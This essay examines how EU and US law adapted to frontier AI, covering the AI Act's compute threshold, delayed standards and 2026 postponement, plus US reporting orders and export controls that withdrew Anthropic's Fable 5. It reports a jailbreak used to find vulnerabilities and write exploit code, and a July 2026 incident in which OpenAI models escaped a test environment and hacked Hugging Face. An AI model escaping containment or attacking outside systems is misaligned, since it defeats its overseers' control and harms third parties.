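The European Union's AI Act binds AI companies regardless of who funds them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and modelled it on the law for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers had to add a separate chapter for models like the one behind ChatGPT before they passed the Act in 2024. In July 2026 they postponed much of the original part of the Act, nine days before it was due to apply.

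### How the EU regulates products

Since 1985 most EU product-safety laws have set general goals and left the technical details to standards. The law on toys requires that a toy not endanger the children who play with it, but it does not say how firmly a teddy bear's eyes must be attached. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies made up of national ones, set such details. Under their toy standard, an eye more than 6 millimetres across must withstand a pull of 90 newtons, about the weight of nine kilograms.

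A manufacturer states what its product is for. It then checks the product against the law's requirements for that use or, for some riskier products, pays an independent "notified body" to do so. If the product passes, the manufacturer adds the CE mark and can sell it anywhere in the EU.

Manufacturers do not have to follow the standards, but they have a strong reason to. If a product meets a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal (a "harmonised standard"), authorities must presume that it also meets the parts of the law the standard covers. A manufacturer that does not follow the standard has to show in some other way that its product is safe enough.

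### Why a general-purpose model did not fit

The 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI and put most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or if its purpose appeared on a list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of listed uses. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market, must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate enough for its purpose.

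This works reasonably well for a CV sorter. The provider knows what the software is for, so it can test the software on a few thousand old applications and check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. But a large language model can sort CVs, mark exams, write poems and answer medical questions, and its developer may not state any of these as its purpose. If the duties depend on the stated purpose, that developer has no duties. A small firm that turns the model into a CV sorter then becomes the provider, and must answer for training data it has never seen. Treating every such model as high-risk would instead have required the developer to test it for every use on the list, including many that no customer wanted.

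*The EU's Pacing Problem* (Tekla Emborg, Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that the original proposal for the Act did not define general-purpose AI or anticipate the rise of models like ChatGPT. Ignorance only partly excuses this, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020, and that earlier model could do many different tasks. National governments, which amend EU laws through the Council, added general-purpose AI to a draft in November 2021. They agreed on their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared, and left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules would apply to such systems.

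### The added chapter and the dispute of 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties specifically for the developers of these models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November, preferring codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to compete with American developers. Emborg's article also describes industry lobbying to keep such models out of the Act. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, and the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024.

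The compromise added a new chapter to the product rules, with duties that apply whatever a model is for. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

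Lawmakers needed some way to decide which models were capable enough to pose systemic risk. They chose the amount of computing used in training, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. For a typical language model, engineers estimate this as

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, nearly four times the threshold.

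The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but a provider can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test the model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold or learning that it will reach it.

### What a training threshold misses

The threshold leaves out the computing that a model uses when it answers. Producing $T$ tokens takes roughly

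$$C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2NT$$

operations. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens. Its training took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold. A direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as much, and the model may solve problems it would otherwise have failed. But its training total is still $6 \times 10^{24}$, so the Act's presumption treats it exactly as before.

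Teaching a model to reason like this usually takes extra training, which does count toward the threshold. More efficient training methods also weaken the threshold, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional.

The largest developers are still covered, since they train with far more than $10^{25}$ operations, although a provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The threshold is more likely to miss a smaller developer's model that was trained with less compute but, given time to reason, can do things that only much larger models could do in 2023. The Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk anyway, but this only helps if officials already know enough about the model to suspect it. The threshold was meant to identify risky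 models without requiring that knowledge.

### Standards that did not arrive

The high-risk rules depend on standards because the Act states its requirements generally. For example, a CV sorter must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a provider cannot tell from the Act how many mistakes that allows or how to measure them. American boiler inspectors had much the same difficulty under the steamboat law of 1838. The European Commission explained in its revised request for standards that a system that follows the listed standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

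The lack of standards can also change who has to check a product. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, manufacturers whose product contains high-risk AI can check it themselves only if standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent assessor, must check it.

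These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, and from the standards bodies and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for the standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | They miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates the request and moves the deadline to August |
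| August 2025 | They miss the second deadline |
| June–July 2026 | They approve and publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect after the Commission lists it in the Official Journal |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard's publication in July 2026, but companies could not claim the presumption of conformity until October, nearly a year and a half after the original deadline. Accounts therefore date the standard to either July or October.

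The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, keeps documents and controls changes. It leaves the hardest questions open, such as what error rate is acceptable for a CV sorter. The other standards were still in development in October 2026.

The standards were delayed partly because the Commission requested them fourteen months before the EU published the Act, so the committees began work on a text that was still changing. Experts from many countries also had to agree on subjects such as discrimination, which are much harder to test than the strength of a toy. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let some drafts skip a final vote, which suggests that their own procedures had also caused delay.

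The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies do not deliver. Companies that followed these would have had the same presumption of conformity, but the Commission had not produced any by the time lawmakers postponed the rules.

### The postponement of July 2026

In November 2025, the Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Under the proposal, the rules would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than fixed final dates. Parliament and the Council kept the final dates but dropped the link to the standards. Companies therefore know when the rules will start, but if the standards committees are late again, the rules will start without standards. Keeping the link, however, would have given companies' experts on those committees a reason to work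 slowly to gain their companies more time.

According to the official text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The presidents of both signed it on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. (The research service's timeline dates its adoption to 29 May, but the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the record of the vote, also gives 16 June.)

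| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for existing ones |
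| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for the listed uses were delayed by sixteen months, but some effects of the delay will last longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the exemption covers new copies of the same model. A company that launches a CV sorter in November 2027 can keep selling it without complying, as long as the design stays the same. Frequent updates may end many of these exemptions fairly soon. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

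The EU can also add a rule quickly, as it did with the ban on sexual images. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal, but it took effect about a year after that proposal. It was easier to agree on than a measure of accuracy, because hardly anyone defended the apps and the harm was obvious.

### Sensible sequencing or bought time?

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union defends the delay by arguing that standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities should be in place before the rules apply. All three were late. Starting without them, it argues, would have raised costs and left each country to interpret vague duties in its own way.

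*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) replies that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". Raposo had already argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and finds that the amendment largely leaves these problems in place. Other critics think enforcement is too weak. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, and that a law once hailed as a blueprint had become a cautionary tale.

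By July 2026 a delay was probably the better choice, because companies could not have known what most of the high-risk rules required and many of the authorities meant to enforce them were not ready. These reasons justify postponing the rules once the standards were missing, but they do not explain why the Commission did not use its own power to write specifications after the committees had missed two deadlines. The delay also leaves people with less protection if a faulty hiring or credit system rejects them before December 2027, although older anti-discrimination and data protection laws still cover them to some extent.

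Raposo's word "cosmetic" is a little too strong for the amendment. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only makes a product more convenient, and they moved AI in machinery under the separate machinery law. They also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. But whether a system is high-risk still depends largely on its stated purpose, which was the difficulty in 2021, and the amendment did not change the $10^{25}$ threshold.

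### What the Commission can change by itself

The Act lets the Commission make some updates through delegated acts, without a new law. For example, it can change the computing threshold, add other measures of a model's capability, or add uses to the high-risk list. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

In 2023 Parliament proposed letting the Commission add whole new areas to the list of high-risk uses, but the final Act only lets it add or modify uses within the existing eight areas, such as education and employment. The Commission could add a new kind of software for monitoring workers, for instance, but probably not companion chatbots. Emborg favoured the broader power as a remedy for slow legislation. It would have given unelected officials more influence, but Parliament and the Council could still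 have blocked any change.

The Commission does not appear to have used either power by early December 2026. The biggest changes so far came through ordinary legislation, which took about eight months from proposal to publication. That is fast for an EU law, but lawmakers faced a fixed deadline and most of the changes eased requirements on companies.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is another way to update the rules. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office with advice from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, roughly ten weeks late. Companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter deals with four risks in particular: cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code,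 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A code of practice is much quicker to write than standards because fewer bodies have to approve it, but it carries less legal weight. Following a code gives a provider no presumption of conformity with the Act, and the 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models, so their providers had nothing with more legal weight to rely on.

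So far, the European Commission seems to have clarified the code rather than rewritten it. The Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), explains one commitment, which requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks it. The report's detailed checklist should help companies but does not change what they signed.

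### How the Act treats AI agents

The Act has no separate duties for AI agents. The company that trained the underlying model has the duties in the general-purpose chapter, and the agent's provider has the high-risk duties if the agent's stated purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent sold for screening job applicants will therefore come under the hiring rules in December 2027. If the provider sells an agent for general office work and a customer tells it to screen applicants, it is much less clear who is responsible. The Act can treat a customer who changes a system's purpose as its new provider, but that customer may only have typed an instruction.

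The AI Office generally supervises both an agent and its underlying model if the same company made them. If another firm built the agent, a national authority usually supervises that firm, while the AI Office oversees the model's developer.

The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that notified bodies use to state which kinds of AI they are competent to assess. The term appears as an example of emerging technologies that no other code covers. The entry creates no duty for anyone who makes or uses an agent, though the Commission can revise the list by delegated act.

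An incident in July 2026 exposed another weakness in treating AI as a product. OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the investigation that Uuk summarises, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Product law can reasonably wait until a toy goes on sale, since a toy in a designer's workshop cannot hurt the public, but an AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

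The Commission has nonetheless begun to use its new powers. The AI Office sent its first formal questions to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

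Officials will find the answers hard to check. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. An open letter to EU leaders that November complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing use and test results. On 16 November the Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers, discussed whether its future advice should cover AI agents or AI companions.

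## Old legal powers used on frontier AI in the United States

By early December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Two presidents used older laws instead. Joe Biden used a Korean War statute on military supplies to make AI developers report on their models. Under Donald Trump, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models within hours. Both are cases of conversion, the use of an existing power for a new purpose.

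### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could put military orders ahead of civilian ones and increase the supply of goods such as steel. Doing this requires knowing what industry can produce, so the Act also lets the government demand information from companies. Biden used that power in an executive order of 30 October 2023. It required reports from any company training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the threshold the EU later chose. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, protection against theft and safety test results, but they did not need permission to train or release the models.

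Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its intended scope. The Civitas Institute argues more broadly that neither this Act nor the related emergency laws let a president vet models before release. It cites the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize steel mills, even during the Korean War. Biden's reporting requirement seems easier to defend than vetting would be, because the Act expressly covers collecting information. But regular reports on a chatbot's safety test results are very different from a survey of whether factories can supply an army.

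In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months.

### The order to Anthropic

The Week's *AI* describes how Trump spent most of the next year and a half removing restrictions on AI and then changed course. In May 2026 he dropped a planned order on frontier models at the last moment, although Lawfare considered the order about as mild as a serious response could be. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409 (2026), which set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences.

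Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cybersecurity defence. After the release, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and used it to find software vulnerabilities. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and had turned to export controls when that failed (*Scoop*, 2026).

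Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the order was a last resort against a company that had refused to fix or withdraw its model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the danger and that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

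Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had given the same task to at least eight other models, including some much weaker ones and two from OpenAI, and that all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers.

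### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department normally changes export controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never for anything as broad as all foreign access to a model.

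Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter's legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That section fits better, but it still requires an export.

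Sending a model's weights, or parameters, abroad would clearly be an export. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, called a "deemed export", if it amounts to a "release". But someone who uses Fable over the internet sends questions and gets answers without ever receiving the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

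The Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology alone was not a "release". In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best argument is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the comparison with software weakens this argument, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes, with much effort, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers could themselves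 be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

The order probably went further than the law allowed for ordinary users. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

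### How both restrictions ended

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Switches off both models after Lutnick's letter | |
| 25 June | | News breaks that the White House has asked it to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | Gets approval to restore Mythos for a group of US organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | Announces the end of the controls | |
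| 1 July | Restores Fable worldwide | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the option of reimposing them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Officials had therefore used a power over exports to set continuing conditions on how a company releases its products.

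Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI never received a legal order, but this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" (The National, 2026) and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks but did not say what they were (Fortune, 2026).

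When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had permission for the public release, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers such testing voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. This argument is persuasive for later releases but explains OpenAI's behaviour less well, since Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the order to Anthropic.

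### Presidential regulation and the need for speed

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman had already described this way of governing in a 2025 article, *Presidential Regulation*. The term means a president's use of his own powers to regulate the economy "in ways not explicitly contemplated or directed by Congress" (quoted in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship). Biden's use of the Defense Production Act for AI is one of their examples. They argue that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation by statute or ordinary agency rule. An agency usually has to publish a draft and answer comments, and a court can review the result. A president acting directly avoids most of these checks and can choose which experts and interest groups to hear.

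Lutnick's letter fits the definition only loosely, because he runs a department and was using a statute that gives it authority over exports. But that statute exempts export controls from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so the effect was much the same. OpenAI's case is further from ordinary law, because a court can't strike down an informal request.

The events of 2026 support the charge of secrecy, since the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. The evidence of instability is also strong. Trump cancelled Biden's order, abandoned one of his own, and signed another that ruled out licences. Ten days later his Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, which it dropped after eighteen days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the approach volatile. Statutes can be unstable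 too. The EU postponed much of its AI Act days before the rules were due to apply, but companies there had eight months' notice of the proposal.

Even opponents of AI regulation disliked the order to Anthropic. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who predicted that unexplained export controls would make companies hold back new models. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, AI executives who had backed Trump because he promised to leave them alone were asking for formal rules.

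Defenders of the order can argue that nothing else was quick enough. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, faster than any legislature could have, and a simple request had failed. Just Security, which is critical of the order, accepts that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules for AI.

This is a good defence of officials who believed the danger was serious and had only existing laws to use, but a weaker defence of the system. Congress could have passed a law years earlier that let an agency block a model within a day, on stated grounds and with a quick appeal, much as stock exchanges agree in advance on rules for automatically pausing trading in a crash. Anthropic itself supports giving the government such a power, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded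 in technical facts". A fast procedure also does little good if officials misjudge the danger, as they may have done in this case.

### A testing centre without powers

The federal body that tests frontier models began in late 2023 as the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Technology Policy Institute interpreted this as a decision that testing models before release was not the government's job. If so, the decision did not last, because a year later the centre was testing Anthropic's safeguards and GPT-5.6. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" to "AI".

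The centre cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the FDA has far more products to review, but $10 million is very little for examining the most complicated products of some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic has promised to lend the government staff and computing power for tests. This should improve the tests, but it also makes the examiners dependent on a company they are examining.

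Other agencies run the new scheme for early access. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days from 2 June to design the scheme and create a classified test of hacking ability that determines which models it covers. The government had still not published the scheme by 13 October, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers.

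The administration has also sought promises from the companies. In late September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact after meeting the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Kornbluh quotes a description of the pact as "morally binding" and points out that companies had made similar promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

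Companies' voluntary promises may still have some legal force. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, urged companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a company publicly promises to test its models and then does not, an attorney general could accuse it of deceiving customers, which would be another conversion of an old legal power, in this case consumer law.

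### What the Supreme Court changed

From 1984, the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency can still use discretion that Congress has clearly given it, but it takes a larger risk when it stretches an old word to cover a new technology. The ruling therefore makes conversion harder for ordinary agencies, because conversion depends on vague wording.

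The Court has also let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, as Kornbluh explains. Since 1935 it had allowed Congress to protect these officials from dismissal without a good reason. Presidents Ford and Carter took years to change the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated trucking, because they did it mainly by filling seats as they came free. A president who can dismiss commissioners can change an agency's policy much faster, and the next president can change it back just as fast, so companies will have less reason to rely on the agency's rules.

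Meyer and Sitaraman attribute presidential regulation partly to deadlock in Congress and partly to courts' declining deference to agencies. Courts still tend to defer to presidents on foreign affairs and national security. An administration that wants to act on AI therefore has a reason to describe the problem as a matter of exports or foreign threats, even when it is mostly worried about how a company releases a product at home.

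### State laws and attempts to override them

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier AI, but California and New York have. California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to state officials. Neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

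Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that California will soon start to designate and oversee private organisations that verify AI risks. Thirty-eight states have enacted some kind of AI law, according to the Platte Institute's *Research Note*.

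Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them through Congress. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the Senate voted 99–1 in mid-2025 to remove a pause on such laws from a budget bill, and supporters of the pause later tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that lets the attorney general sue states with burdensome AI laws and lets the government withhold money from them, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

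The order cannot repeal a state law. The Platte Institute notes that courts have been sceptical of presidents who try to override state laws, because that power belongs mainly to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating the development of frontier AI. It has a reasonable argument, since a model trained in one state is used in all of them. But *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that the White House does not want federal rules to replace the state rules.

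### How long each response took

| Response | Time to adopt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order | 11 months after ChatGPT's release | Trump revoked it in less than 15 months |
| California's SB 53 | 34 months after ChatGPT's release | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly 37 months after ChatGPT's release | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's audit law | About 43 months after ChatGPT's release | Developers do not yet need audits |
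| Federal statute | None after four years | |
| Export controls on Anthropic | 3 days after the models' release | Commerce lifted them after 18 days |
| Request to OpenAI | Before the model's release | OpenAI released the model to everyone 13 days after the limited launch |

The quickest responses were also the shortest-lived, partly because a fast decision is easy to reverse and partly because officials meant the two restrictions of June 2026 to be temporary. The three-day count excludes the work Congress did in 2018, when it gave Commerce the power that Lutnick used. The states had no such earlier work to build on. California took about twenty months from the introduction of the bill its governor vetoed to the signing of SB 53, which is still much faster than Congress.

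### Regulatory debt, or enough law already?

Ramzanali and Lenhart compare reliance on old laws to technical debt in programming. Patching a program instead of rewriting it is often sensible when time is short, but each patch makes the next change harder, until the team has to stop and rebuild. A government builds up "regulatory debt" in the same way when it handles new technologies with laws written for other industries and purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart count the June restrictions as such patches. They add that AI depends on markets in personal data, cloud computing and app stores that Congress never properly regulated, so a law covering only a few frontier developers would leave much of the debt in place. They want Congress to rewrite the rules and create an expert agency.

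The comparison between outdated laws and debt works well for export controls. Lawyers had to argue over whether answering a question "releases" a technology, when what mattered was whether Fable was safe to offer to the public. The comparison works less well as a general complaint about old laws, because nobody has measured the harm that builds up when outdated laws are left in place, and some old laws fit new technologies without changes.

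In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, Chisholm makes the opposing case for relying on existing laws first, much as *Law Proofing the Future* does. The bans on price-fixing and on discrimination in hiring or lending, for example, apply whether or not a company uses AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Chisholm argues that judges learn more from real disputes than rule-makers do from hypothetical ones. He also warns that regulators are blamed for the harm they allow but seldom for the benefits they delay. American drone operators, for example, generally must still keep their drones in sight because a rule proposed in 2025 to relax this has yet to take effect.

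General law works best in cases like Air Canada's, where one customer lost a modest sum, knew who was responsible and could prove it, and the airline could easily pay. After a cyberattack on a power grid, however, victims might never learn which model the attackers had used, and the damage could exceed anything the model's developer could pay, just as many steamboat owners could not pay when a boiler exploded. General law also mostly applies after someone has been hurt, so it gave officials no obvious way to stop Fable's release in June.

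Chisholm accepts that some dangers may need a rule before anyone is hurt. In those cases, he wants lawmakers to name the danger, show why current law falls short and write a remedy that fits. AI help with serious cyberattacks seems to meet that test, since the government turned to a regulation on foreign military intelligence when it looked for a legal power to use. The case for rewriting the law on data, cloud computing and app stores needs separate evidence, because the dispute over Fable had little to do with any of them.

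## What the cases share and where they differ

Few of the seven responses came as fast as the order that shut down Fable, and few ended as fast. In the table, the date of the first warning is when the problem first became public or reached a body able to act. An effective response is one that dealt with the main danger and lasted.

| Case | Technology the rules assumed | What changed | First warning | First response | First effective response | Trigger | Form of change |
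|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Ordinary accidents, left to the courts | High-pressure boilers | 1824, bill in the House | 1838 Act | 1852 Act | Moselle explosion | Layering |
| Trucks | Railways | Cheap trucks on public roads | 1926, hearings in Congress | 1935 Act | Commission rulings from 1975, then the 1980 Act | The Depression, later new commissioners | Layering, then conversion |
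| Banks | Insured deposits | Money funds and repo | September 2008, run on money funds | Treasury guarantee, same month | None proven | Lehman's bankruptcy | Drift, then layering |
| Share trading | One trading floor | Computers trading in many venues | May 2010, Flash Crash | Single-stock pauses, June 2010 | The same pauses, but the audit trail only in 2024 | Flash Crash | Layering |
| Recombinant DNA | Microbes found in nature | Joined DNA from different organisms | 1973, scientists' request to the Academy | 1974 pause | 1976 guidelines | Scientists' own worries | Layering |
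| EU AI Act | Products with a stated purpose | General-purpose models | November 2021, Council draft | Chapter added before the Act passed in 2024 | Too early to judge | ChatGPT | Layering |
| US powers | Military supplies and exported goods | Models used over the internet | March 2023, open letter | Biden's order, October 2023 | None lasting | ChatGPT, later the Fable jailbreak | Conversion |

Trucks fit these columns worst, because the 1935 Act created the problem that reformers later spent nearly two decades trying to remove.

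### Disasters and first attempts

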